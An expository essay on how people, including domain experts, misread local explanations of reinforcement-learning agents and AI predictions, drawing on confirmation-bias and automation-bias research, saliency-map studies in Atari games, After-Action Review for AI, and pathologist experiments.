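# How people misread local explanations of artificial agents in safety-critical settings

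## Agents, local explanations and confirmation bias

An artificial agent is a system that chooses a sequence of actions in an environment, where each action affects what the system faces next. Agents already play board games and video games, and researchers are developing others to drive vehicles and plan medical treatment. Many recent agents learn how to act using neural networks, which even their developers cannot read directly. Explainable reinforcement learning is the branch of AI research that tries to make such agents understandable. Many of its methods produce local explanations, which are accounts of why an agent chose one action in one situation.

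People who receive local explanations are often domain experts, such as ship's officers or doctors, who interpret them using firm views about what a sensible action looks like. Much of the time this helps, but it can also lead an expert to mistake sound but surprising behaviour for a fault, find support for that belief in the explanation, and take over from an agent that was working properly. An expert can also leave a failing agent in control because its explanation looks familiar.

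### A ferry that turns early

In a hypothetical example, an agent steers a small ferry towards a harbour. A cargo ship three miles away is crossing from the right. Further ahead on the same side, a fishing boat is drifting into the water that the ferry would need for a later turn. Once a minute, the agent chooses whether to hold course or turn right.

The rule that maps each situation to an action is the agent's policy. In reinforcement learning the agent acquires this rule by trial and error, acting, receiving numerical rewards and adjusting so as to collect as much reward as it can over time. Suppose the ferry's designers set three rewards: +50 for reaching the harbour, −1 for each minute under way, and −100 for passing another vessel too closely. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula for the total reward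 from moment t onwards, called the return:

G_t = r_{t+1} + γ·r_{t+2} + γ²·r_{t+3} + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ, the discount factor, sets how much distant rewards count. A penalty of 100 that comes ten steps after the first reward counts as about 35 if γ is 0.9, and as the full 100 if γ is 1. The ferry example uses 1 to keep the sums simple.

A Q-value is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. For example, an agent might estimate that turning now would mean a 24-minute trip with a 2% chance of a close pass, while holding course would mean a 20-minute trip with a 15% chance.

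| Action now | Arrival | Time | Close passes | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right | +50 | −24 | −2 | 24 |
| Hold course | +50 | −20 | −15 | 15 |

The ferry turns, although the reward for the coming minute is −1 whichever action it takes. An observer with one-step information, meaning knowledge of only the current or next action, cannot see why turning is better. That requires multi-step information, meaning knowledge of the actions and outcomes that the agent expects to come next.

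### What the officer might see

The officer on watch sees the ferry turn right and asks for an explanation, because she would have held course for a few more minutes. The explanation she gets depends on the method used to produce it.

A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to the action. For this turn, it might give 0.6 to the cargo ship's bearing and distance, 0.3 to the fishing boat's position and 0.1 to the ferry's own speed. A saliency map is a feature attribution drawn over an image, so the officer would see a radar picture with a bright patch on the cargo ship and a fainter one on the fishing boat.

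*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways to compute such a map. Gradient methods estimate how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the network's output. Occlusion methods cover part of the image and measure how much the output changes. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through the network and divides the output among the pixels, so that the pixel scores add up to it. A deep Q-network takes in an image and outputs one Q-value per action, and the map explains the Q-value of the action under study. The ferry's map would therefore divide the 24 points for turning across the radar picture. It would leave out the 15 points for holding course, and a map for holding course might well highlight the same cargo ship.

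Reward decomposition splits the Q-value by type of reward, as the table above does. It shows the officer that turning loses 4 points on time and gains 13 on avoided close passes, but not which vessel the agent expects to pass too closely, or when.

A contrastive explanation says why an agent chose one action over a named alternative, which researchers call the foil. For the ferry, it might read, "Holding course now leaves a 15% chance of a close pass, because the fishing boat will narrow the gap; turning now leaves 2%." The foil usually comes from what the user expected. In the opening example of *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a user expects the agent to go up, but it goes down, and the method responds to the alternative the user proposes. This addresses the user's surprise directly, but it covers only the alternative the user thought to name.

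These explanations all concern a single turn. A global explanation describes how the agent behaves across many situations. It can be a strategy summary, which is a selection of clips showing the agent in important situations, or a surrogate, which is a simpler model, such as a decision tree, that imitates the policy. Either might show the officer that the ferry turns early whenever a second vessel is about to take away its room to maneuver, and seldom otherwise. Gajcin and Dusparic report that, in one tree-based surrogate method, a deeper tree earns more reward but is harder to follow.

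*Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents an interface that lets users ask an agent why it took an action, why it did not take another, and when it takes that action. These questions correspond roughly to local, contrastive and global explanation. An officer on an autonomous ferry would need a local explanation to learn which inputs led to a particular turn, and a global one, such as clips of the ferry in different situations, to learn how it usually behaves.

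Attributions and saliency maps also leave out the agent's goal. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) classifies explanations by how much of the agent's purpose they include. The lowest level, called reaction explanations, covers how the system interpreted an input and how that input affected the output, with no mention of a goal. A saliency map that highlights a cargo ship is an explanation of this type. The officer has to supply the purpose herself, and she will draw it from what she already believes about ships or about this ferry.

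### Move 37 and the trouble with surprise

The ferry's early turn is unexpected-but-valid behaviour, meaning an action that a competent observer did not foresee but that is safe and serves the task. The best-known case is from the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that combined learned networks with look-ahead search, played Lee Sedol, a professional of the highest rank. Dazeley and colleagues recount that its 37th move in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators and turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. David Silver, a DeepMind researcher, reportedly had no insight into the move either until he looked into the program's calculations.

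Expertise was not enough to tell whether move 37 was brilliant or a blunder. People found out from the course of the game and, in Silver's case, from looking at the numbers. The case is a limited guide to safety-critical work. A bad move in Go can at worst lose a game, so nobody had to decide within minutes whether to take over from AlphaGo. People also remember the move because it worked. Many of an agent's surprising actions are simply errors, and a supervisor who concluded from move 37 that surprising actions should be trusted would be badly prepared for those errors.

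Someone on the ferry has to decide whether to intervene. Runtime intervention means that a human stops, overrides or takes over from an agent while it is operating. The human can intervene or not, and the agent's behaviour can be good or bad, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Officer takes over | Officer leaves the agent in control |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour sound** | Unnecessary intervention | Correct restraint |
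| **Behaviour faulty** | Correct intervention | Missed intervention |

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) sets out two related terms from human-factors research. Misuse of automation is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it, often after false alarms. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between them. An officer who takes over at every surprise will never miss a surprising fault, but will also cancel every good early turn.

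*Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) measured missed faults and false alarms separately in a user study of learned agents. The researchers overrode the agent's decisions at ten time steps in each task, including a driving task and a StarCraft II combat task, and asked participants to report abnormal behaviour. They recorded the share of abnormal decisions that participants found and the share of reported decisions that were not abnormal, using peer review to decide which reports were correct. The second figure measures how often people mistake valid but surprising behaviour for a fault. However, participants only reported what they saw, which is easier than taking control. How many false alarms a supervisor should tolerate depends on the consequences of each type of error, which are seldom equally serious.

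### Confirmation bias

In his research review *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) uses the term for seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour existing beliefs, expectations or a hypothesis in hand. He stresses that the process is mostly unwitting. Unlike a lawyer who knowingly builds a one-sided case, people with confirmation bias believe they are weighing the evidence. The effect appears even with hypotheses that they have no reason to care about.

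The classic demonstration of confirmation bias is Wason's (1960) *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. Each student wrote down further sets of three numbers, with reasons for choosing them, and Wason said only whether each set fitted the rule. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

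The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Six students announced it on their first attempt. Twenty-two first announced a wrong rule, most often "increasing intervals of two", and one never announced a rule.

A student who suspects that the numbers must go up by twos tries 8, 10, 12 and hears that it fits. Every other set that goes up by twos would fit too, because any set that follows the guess also follows the true rule. Only a set that breaks the guess but follows the true rule, such as 1, 2, 3, can expose the error. For each student, Wason divided the number of sets that clashed with the student's written reasons by the number that agreed with them. This ratio averaged 1.79 among students who were right first time and 0.24 among those who were wrong. Those who were wrong also stopped sooner, after 3.7 sets on average against 8.

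Nickerson recounts an early objection to Wason's interpretation by the psychologist Wetherick, who argued that a student may pick 3, 5, 7 because it fits her favoured rule or because she wants to rule out another, and that the choice alone does not show which. Wason answered with further analyses and experiments in which many participants still showed no grasp of falsification. The objection still has some force. Trying cases that fit one's guess is often a sensible way to test it, but it fails badly when the true rule is broader than the guess.

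A supervisor of an agent can easily be in that position. Suppose the officer believes that the ferry avoids large ships. She replays its past encounters with large ships and sees it turn early in most of them. The ferry's actual policy is to turn early whenever it is about to run out of room, which often happens near large ships. The replays will keep supporting her belief until she looks at what the ferry does around small boats.

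Confirmation bias affects how people interpret evidence as well as how they search for it. In an experiment by Darley and Gross that Nickerson describes, two groups watched the same videotape of a child taking an academic test. The group that believed the child came from a well-off home rated her ability above grade level, while the group that believed she came from a poor home rated it below. Similarly, the officer interprets a bright patch on the cargo ship as alarm, while a colleague who trusts the ferry interprets the same patch as attention.

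In biased weighting, a person recognizes that evidence contradicts their belief but gives it too little weight. For example, an officer might notice the fainter patch on the fishing boat but dismiss it as noise. Nickerson cites work suggesting that people need less evidence to accept a hypothesis they hold than to reject it.

Most of these experiments had people judge number rules or other people. Researchers have begun to measure separately whether experts, such as pathologists, treat the output of an AI system in the same way.

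### Automation bias

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* discusses it alongside confirmation bias in clinical practice. A doctor with confirmation bias gives too much weight to findings that support the diagnosis she already presumes. With automation bias, she stops searching once she has the system's guidance, so the conclusion she favours comes from the system rather than from her.

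In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured the effect with 80 students on a simulated flight task. Half had a monitoring aid that prompted them about events, and Skitka told them that the aid was fallible but their gauges were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave a directive that the gauges contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives. The aided students still gave more correct responses overall, about 89 against 84, so relying on the aid was not unreasonable, but their errors were concentrated on the events where it failed.

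*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of automation bias, in which users never check available evidence that contradicts the machine, from a strong form, in which they know of that evidence and follow the machine anyway. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the bias persists with newer AI tools, though its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

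When the ferry swings right, an officer with automation bias assumes that the turn is correct and does not intervene. This does no harm if the turn is sound, but she should have intervened if a faulty sensor caused it. The officer who already believes that the ferry overreacts to large ships sees the turn as another example and takes the controls, perhaps unnecessarily. Automation bias and confirmation bias can therefore lead supervisors to respond to the same surprise in opposite ways. But confirmation bias strengthens whatever a person already believes, so if an officer believes that the ferry is reliable, both biases discourage her from intervening.

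Under-trust is sometimes a larger problem than over-trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with a sample from the military academy at West Point. The public sample rejected correct advice in 45.1% of cases and the West Point sample in 44.4%, and both groups did this significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice (718 cases against 143 among the public). The study did not cover errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. These errors matter a great deal with agents that act on their own. The ferry's officer goes along with the agent by doing nothing, whereas Skitka's students had to press a button to follow the aid.

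Romeo and Conti's (2025) review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, concludes that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier findings which suggest that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A saliency map of the ferry's turn gives the officer very little she can check.

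### Faithful and still misread

An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the agent's action. An unfaithful explanation can obviously mislead. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), which presents a method for showing the outcomes an agent expects, warns that if the method fails, it could attribute a wrong intention to the agent and prompt unnecessary or harmful correction. The paper's proofs rule this out for simple agents that store their Q-values in a table, but not for deep Q-networks. Better methods can reduce that risk, but they do less to prevent readers from drawing wrong conclusions from an accurate explanation.

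Bayes' rule shows how this happens. Let H be the officer's hypothesis that the ferry overreacts to large ships, and let D be the bright patch on the cargo ship. The likelihood ratio, P(D | H) / P(D | not H), determines how far D should change her belief in H. It is the probability of the patch if she is right, divided by its probability if she is wrong. An overreacting agent would very likely produce the patch, say with probability 0.9. A sound agent would be just as likely to produce it, because no competent navigator ignores a crossing cargo ship. The ratio is therefore 0.9 / 0.9, or 1, so if she thought H was 30% likely before seeing the patch, she should still think it is 30% likely afterwards.

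People tend to consider only how probable the evidence is if their hypothesis is true, and not how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Nickerson calls this pseudodiagnosticity. He cites experiments in which drawing a coloured bead from a bag made people more confident in their guess about the bag's contents, even though the draw was equally probable if the guess was wrong. An officer reading an agent's explanation makes the same mistake when she sees what her hypothesis led her to expect and counts it as support, without considering whether she would have seen it anyway.

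The same map also contains evidence that distinguishes between the two explanations. Suppose the fainter patch on the fishing boat has a probability of 0.2 if the ferry merely avoids large ships and 0.8 if it is planning around the lost room. This one-to-four ratio should reduce her suspicion that the ferry merely avoids large ships from 30% to about 10%. She can still come away more convinced of the wrong explanation, even though nothing in the map is false.

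People have trouble telling their own confirmation bias from understanding. Wason's students were told to wait until they were highly confident before announcing a rule, and 22 of the 29 still announced a wrong one. In a mock jury study that Nickerson reports, participants who used the evidence selectively to build one story were more confident in their verdicts than those who weighed both sides. Ignoring evidence that doesn't fit can make a story feel complete, which is satisfying.

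Wason could tell his students that they were wrong, but the officer who takes control from the ferry's agent never sees how the agent's planned turn would have ended. She steers past the cargo ship herself, nothing goes wrong, and the safe passage looks like proof that she was right to step in.

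## Saliency maps and feature scores of agents in games and simulations

Researchers who study agents in video games can rewind the game, move an object and see whether the agent still acts the same way, so they can check the explanations that people infer from a saliency map. A ship's officer cannot replay an encounter in the harbour with the cargo ship moved to see whether the ferry still turns. Most of the agents in this section are learned policies. The exception is the agent used to study After-Action Review for AI, which combines learned networks with look-ahead search.

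### What researchers saw in the maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how other researchers had used saliency maps of agents that play Atari video games. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that made claims about what an agent was doing, 46 claims in all. All 46 equated the bright parts of the map with what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered a reason for its behaviour. Only three came with any further experiment, and one of those consisted of collecting more saliency maps from more games.

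Some of the claims attribute human feelings and thoughts to the agent. In a racing game, the bright patch on the saliency map moved from the other cars to the counter of cars left to overtake, and the researchers wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance". Another team wrote that an agent playing a submarine game had noticed a diver, mistaken it for an enemy and shot at it.

Atrey and colleagues call such claims subjective because a saliency method has no definition of "celebrating" or "aiming" and no way to measure either. Many are unfalsifiable. For example, it is hard to think of an observation that would show that the agent had not misunderstood the diver. Some researchers hedged their claims. One team called its interpretation speculation. Another suggested training an agent that couldn't see the score, to check whether the original agent had relied on it, but few researchers ran this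 check.

According to Atrey and colleagues, part of the problem is that people see a game as a set of interacting objects and assume that the network divides up the screen in the same way. The misreadings came from specialists interpreting their own systems, and later experiments found that professional data scientists also misused attribution tools.

Occlusion methods make saliency maps by blurring or painting over part of the screen, which creates pictures that the game could never produce. The network was never trained on such pictures, so its response to them may reveal little about how it plays.

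### Moving the tunnel

Atrey and colleagues proposed changing the game's state instead of editing the screen image. They used Toybox, which recreates several Atari games and lets researchers set the position of every object. The game then draws the new screen, so the agent sees one that could occur in play.

The first case was Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A player who opens a tunnel through the wall can send the ball behind it and clear many bricks. According to a popular account, agents learn to aim at tunnels. The saliency map seemed to support this because it showed a bright patch on the gap in the bricks.

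From this pattern, the researchers first hypothesised that the bricks are bright because the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and that it therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. They then slid the whole wall sideways, including the tunnel. If the hypothesis were right, the bright patch would have moved with the tunnel. Instead, it faded when the wall moved left and grew stronger when the wall moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.

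This rules out the idea that the map reveals a general skill of recognising tunnels. It leaves open a narrower habit, since an agent that usually opens its tunnel in one place may have learned only about that place. More replays of ordinary games would not have distinguished the two explanations. Wason's students had the same problem when they tested only examples that fit their guesses.

The team's second case went further by comparing the map with how well the agent played. In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the player must cover every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. The score displayed on the screen was often as bright in the map as the player's character. Amidar is deterministic, so the same moves always lead to the same results. This suggested that the agent might be using the score to keep its place in a memorised route and find its next move.

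To test it, the researchers falsified the displayed score in four ways:

- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 time steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 at similar intervals.
- They froze it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

They then recorded the agent's reward and the brightness of the score over the first 1,000 time steps, averaging 50 runs. The false scores reduced the reward to differing degrees, usually because the agent died early, but the brightness of the score hardly changed. For the type of map that masks whole objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, where 1 would mean they moved together perfectly. Two other types of map gave similarly weak correlations.

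The agent played worse when the score was false, so the saliency map correctly marked the score as important. But the map looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or heading for an early death, so someone watching it for signs of trouble would have seen little change.

In a third case, also from Amidar, enemies seemed to grow brighter in the saliency maps as they approached the player, as though the agent were watching for danger. Over 1,000 frames, the object-based map showed no consistent link between brightness and distance for the five enemies. In ordinary play, a map based on blurring showed nearer enemies as slightly brighter, with correlations between brightness and distance of −0.19 to −0.32. Most of that pattern disappeared when the researchers changed the enemies' positions.

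Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. Their results show that a plausible interpretation of a saliency map can fail the first time someone tests it. However, they studied only one kind of agent, which they describe as an arbitrary choice, in two simple games, so the results don't show how often such interpretations are wrong.

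### Predicting an agent's next attack

Atrey and colleagues examined the maps but did not study how people read them. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recruited 124 people at Oregon State University. None had studied computer science or taken an AI course, but most had at least ten hours' experience with strategy games, the kind used in the study.

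The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game built for the study. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four areas of the map. Participants first predicted its target and gave a reason, and then saw what it did. What else they saw depended on which of four groups they were in:

- The control group saw only the move, its consequences and the score.
- The saliency group also saw maps of which objects and properties affected the agent's estimates.
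- The rewards group also saw a reward decomposition for each action, drawn as bars for six types of reward, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones.
- The last group saw both the maps and the bars.

At the end, participants wrote down how they thought the agent made decisions, and the researchers graded these answers to assess their mental models, or understanding of how the agent worked. Each of four basic concepts, such as the aim of maximising the score, was worth 25%. Finer points, such as noticing that the agent took its future score into account, raised the grade slightly, and errors lowered it slightly.

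Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005, meaning that a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 200 if the explanations made no difference). With the groups pooled, people who saw bars scored significantly higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012). People who saw maps also scored higher than those who didn't, but the difference missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.086).

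The bars also helped some people find a real flaw. The agent predicted heavy penalties for harming its own side, even when it was attacking enemies. It had learned these estimates while making occasional random moves, some of which hit friendly units, and the estimates remained after the random moves stopped. Eight participants noticed the flaw, and all eight had seen the bars. The maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to dying. Of the 15 people who noticed this, 10 had seen the maps.

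A better description did not reliably lead to better predictions. When the agent's choice was counter-intuitive, every group did worse than the 25% expected from random guessing. At the fourth decision point, 77% of participants wrongly expected the agent to attack a weakened enemy tank that threatened a friendly unit, but it attacked an enemy fort elsewhere. They had already seen three of its decisions, and three of the four groups had also seen explanations, but they still predicted what a sensible human player would do.

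Extra information sometimes made predictions worse. At three decision points, the group with both explanations made the least accurate predictions and the control group made the most accurate. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. Someone deciding whether to take over from an agent needs to predict what it will do next, and the people who described this agent best were sometimes the worst at predicting its actions. The researchers did not ask participants whether a surprising attack was a mistake, so the study shows that people failed to foresee valid behaviour, but it does not show that they would have stopped it.

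### Clips of Pacman, with and without maps

In that study, the researchers hand-picked the decisions that participants saw. Huber and colleagues tested whether the choice of which moments to show matters more than the saliency maps drawn over them. They trained three Pacman agents with different rewards. One earned the game's normal points, one earned points only for eating the power pills that make ghosts edible, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

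The study's 133 online participants watched short video summaries of each agent. Some saw clips chosen at random from the agent's play, while others saw clips chosen by an algorithm that finds moments when the best action's Q-value is far above the second-best, then leaves out near-duplicates. Half of each group also saw saliency maps in green over the video. Participants picked the objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, and chose which of two agents they would want to play on their behalf.

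| Summary | Better agent chosen | Average score for picking objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 54% | 1.50 |
| Random clips with maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| Selected clips | 70% | 2.50 |
| Selected clips with maps | 71% | 2.55 |

Selecting the clips clearly affected the object scores, with or without maps. Adding maps had no statistically significant effect on any result, but two differences hinted at a benefit. With maps, people who saw random clips chose the better agent more often (p = 0.062), and people who saw selected clips described the agents' strategies somewhat better (p = 0.088). The second difference is close to what Anderson and colleagues found for maps, which makes a small benefit more believable.

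Many participants may have ignored the maps, since fewer than one in three of their written reasons mentioned them. Others may have misread them. In pilot sessions, some people thought an agent was good when the bright areas on its map were spread widely over the screen, because they assumed it was considering more information. The map was accurate, but the agent's attention was spread out because it had not yet learned what was important.

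The maps also changed little when Huber and colleagues asked about a different action, so the worry about the ferry's two maps looking alike is justified.

### When a feature score jumps

Agents that control vehicles or robots often take in numbers instead of images, and researchers commonly explain them with SHAP, a method borrowed from game theory. Game theorists use Shapley values to share a payout fairly among the players who earned it. SHAP treats each input as a player and the agent's action as the payout. An input's score is the average change in the action when that input joins every possible group of the other inputs. In practice software estimates this average, because the number of groups grows exponentially. The scores add up as follows:

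action = average action + score of input 1 + score of input 2 + …

Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, warn against reading a change in a score's sign as a change in the input's role. They plotted the scores over time for a simulated robot that swims by turning two joints. At around the tenth time step, one input's score for the first joint dropped from strongly positive to strongly negative. The input still mattered about as much as before, but the joint's movement had reversed. Since the scores must add up to the action, the scores of the most important inputs had to reverse too.

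The ferry agent's scores could mislead an officer in the same way. Suppose the agent controls the rudder angle, which averages zero, and the cargo ship accounts for 60% of each angle. When the rudder moves from 2 degrees to 20, the cargo ship's score rises from 1.2 to 12. An officer watching the scores might think the agent had only just noticed the ship and was panicking. But the score rose only because the agent is turning harder, which she could already see, and the cargo ship still accounts for 60% of the angle.

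Engelhardt and colleagues also tested whether inputs with high scores matter to the agent's success. They averaged the size of each input's scores over many moments, then hid one input at a time by replacing it with its average value and measured how well the agent performed. In five of six simulated tasks, performance tended to fall further when the hidden input had a higher score, with correlations between score and performance ranging from −0.53 to −0.91. In the sixth task, which used a one-legged hopping robot, the correlation was only −0.04 because hiding almost any input made performance collapse.

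Even in some of the other tasks, hiding an input with a low score could make the robot fall over. A low score means an input usually has little effect on the action, but the robot may need that small effect to stay upright. A supervisor who ignored a failing sensor because of its low score could miss a serious danger.

Most of these findings are several years old and come from small agents that play one game or move one simulated robot. The later studies support the caution of Atrey and colleagues but also give some reason to think attributions can be useful. Huber and colleagues found possible benefits in the right setting, and Engelhardt and colleagues found that feature scores usually carry some real information about what an agent needs. Researchers have since tested local and global explanations with safety agents, but the exact figures from small games are a poor guide to how people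 would read explanations of larger systems.

### After-Action Review for AI

Atrey and colleagues addressed misreading by testing the interpretation. Another approach is to give the reader a procedure. The US Army devised the After-Action Review in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from training exercises, and hospitals and fire services have adapted it. In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) adapted it to help people with domain knowledge assess an agent.

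| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | A facilitator explains the setting and the assessment |
| 2. Explain the objective | The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve |
| 3. Say what should happen | The assessor answers before watching the next rounds |
| 4. Identify what happened | The assessor describes the agent's actions |
| 5. Examine why | The assessor suggests reasons, then sees the agent's explanation |
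| 6. Judge the decision | The assessor says what to change and whether to let the agent decide |
| 7. Draw lessons | The assessor reviews the whole session |

Steps 3 to 6 repeat throughout the session. Assessors commit to an answer before they see the agent's move, so they can't later persuade themselves that they expected it all along. They also have to explain the move themselves before they see the agent's explanation, so it can't influence their account. However, in step 3 assessors say what *should* happen, not what they expect the agent to do. Assessors who have just named the move they think is right may be quicker to treat any other move as an error.

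Dodge and colleagues first tried the process with 11 students who knew strategy games. The students watched an agent play a custom game in StarCraft II and saw diagrams of the future moves it had considered. Many said the questions kept their thinking organised. One found the process unhelpful, believing that experience with strategy games was enough to understand the agent. In a second study, participants used the diagrams to show that some of the agent's predictions were false.

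Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) then ran a controlled test, reported in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, in which they asked 65 experienced players to look for faults in the same kind of agent. Everyone saw the same explanation, a diagram of the moves the agent had considered and the outcomes it predicted. The diagram contained ten faults that the researchers had found in the agent's own reasoning, some of which they exaggerated to make them easier to notice. One fault, which a player could spot without knowing anything about neural networks, was a prediction that a building would produce two soldiers in a round, when the rules allow only one.

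| Average per participant | With the process | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that were real faults | 17.9% | 11.6% |

People who used the process found nearly three times as many faults, and a larger share of their reports was correct. They also spent more time on the task, which may explain part of the gain. Both groups predicted the agent's move before seeing it, so prediction alone cannot explain the difference. The process added questions about why the agent had acted and what to change, a fixed way of working through the diagram, and the option to label each problem.

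Participants using the process still missed most faults, and they filed more false alarms as well as more correct reports. On average, they filed about 11 reports that matched none of the ten faults, while participants without the process filed five or six. Some of those reports may reflect reasonable doubts about the agent's play, since the researchers told participants that anything they thought was a problem counted as one. The researchers also told participants in advance that the agent would lose. Both decisions that participants examined contained faults, so the study cannot show whether the process would stop an expert from condemning a sound but surprising move.

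The review also takes time that a supervisor may not have. Participants could spend up to 40 minutes on each decision with the game paused, but the officer on the ferry has a minute before the agent acts again.

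## Experiments that measure confirmation bias in pathologists, data scientists and lay users

The AI systems in this section make predictions but do not act, so they are not agents. One estimates how much of a tissue sample is tumour, another predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan, and others predict apartment prices or a person's income. A person who rejects one of these predictions isn't taking control of anything, so the findings apply to someone like the ferry's officer only by analogy.

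Predictions are easier to study than actions because researchers can ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, then compare both with the correct answer. Researchers cannot detect confirmation bias without recording what people believed beforehand.

### Estimating tumour cells twice

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) studied 28 people who work with pathology samples. Twenty-five were pathologists, and most of the 28 had at least 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can give a false negative if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Pathologists usually estimate it by eye because counting takes too long, and their estimates often differ.

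At least two weeks later, the participants made estimates for the same images again, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working cell detector that was very accurate on about half of the images and made errors of varying size on the rest. The screen also showed one cell the detector had classified as a tumour cell and one it had classified as normal, and participants could display a coloured dot on every cell it had found. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown and blurred after 7.5 seconds.

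The researchers looked for false confirmation, which happens when an AI's error backs up a person's own. They selected cases in which the final estimate was more than five percentage points off, and in which the person's first estimate, the AI's and the final one were all too high or all too low. In these 216 cases, the final estimate was about 0.61 points closer to the AI's for each point closer the first estimate had been.

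A person without confirmation bias could produce the same result. Let I be her initial estimate, A the AI's estimate, F her final estimate and w the weight she gives the AI:

F = (1 − w)·I + w·A

F − A = (1 − w)·(I − A)

Suppose a pathologist always moves 39% of the way towards the AI's estimate, so that 1 − w is 0.61. If she first says 40% and the AI says 50%, she ends at 43.9%, about 6 points from the AI. If the AI says 80%, she ends at 55.6%, about 24 points away, even though she gave both AI estimates the same weight. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed weight could explain their result. The same pattern appears in a table in their appendix, with a slope of 0.52, among final estimates within five points of the truth, which adds to the doubt.

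They therefore ran a second analysis of cases where the first and final estimates were both wrong by more than five points. They split these cases by whether the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the participant's first estimate, and calculated the weights for each group.

| AI's estimate | Cases | Weight on first estimate | Weight on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 15 points | 78 | 0.25 (standard error 0.15) | 0.60 (0.17) |
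| Further away | 139 | 0.47 (0.05) | 0.43 (0.06) |

The researchers conclude that the experts gave more weight to the AI when it agreed with them. This comparison is a better test, because someone with a fixed habit would have the same weights in both rows. However, the figures are too uncertain to support the conclusion. The two weights on the AI differ by 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.18 assuming the two sets of cases are independent, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

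The uncertainty is greatest in the first row because its two estimates are close together. If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 45% and she settles on 42%, it is hard to tell which estimate she followed. The first row's filter also differed from the second's in requiring all the errors to lie in the same direction, which could itself have changed the weights.

Participants were more confident when the AI's estimate was close to theirs (an average of 3.87 on a five-point scale) than when it was further away (3.24). The researchers count this as further evidence of confirmation bias. But a second opinion that agrees is normally a good reason to be more confident, unless both parties tend to make the same mistakes. The images on which people and the AI agreed may also have looked easier.

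The researchers had expected the countdown to strengthen the bias, but the slope fell from 0.65 without it to 0.56 with it. They suggest that automation bias takes over when people are rushed. A simpler explanation follows from the formula above, where the slope is 1 − w and w is the weight on the AI. A rise in w from 0.35 to 0.44 would produce the same drop. A separate measure of reliance on the AI, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure. The countdown apparently made people rely more on the AI, and it may not have changed their confirmation bias at all.

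### One experiment, three biases

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) analysed what appears to be the same experiment for automation bias and anchoring. Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first information one receives, such as a number on a screen.

To count cases of automation bias, the researchers used the 25% tumour content threshold that one type of DNA sequencing requires. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants moved their estimate across this threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected an error in 29 of these cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38, or about 7% of all assisted estimates. The countdown did not change this rate, but the wrong answers were off by an average of 28 points with it, compared with 19 points without it. Overall, the AI still helped. Without a countdown, having the AI's estimate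 reduced people's average error from 13.6 points to 11.7.

The 7% may include ordinary inconsistency, because nobody estimated the same images twice without the AI. A pathologist who estimates 26% one month might well estimate 24% the next, even without any outside influence.

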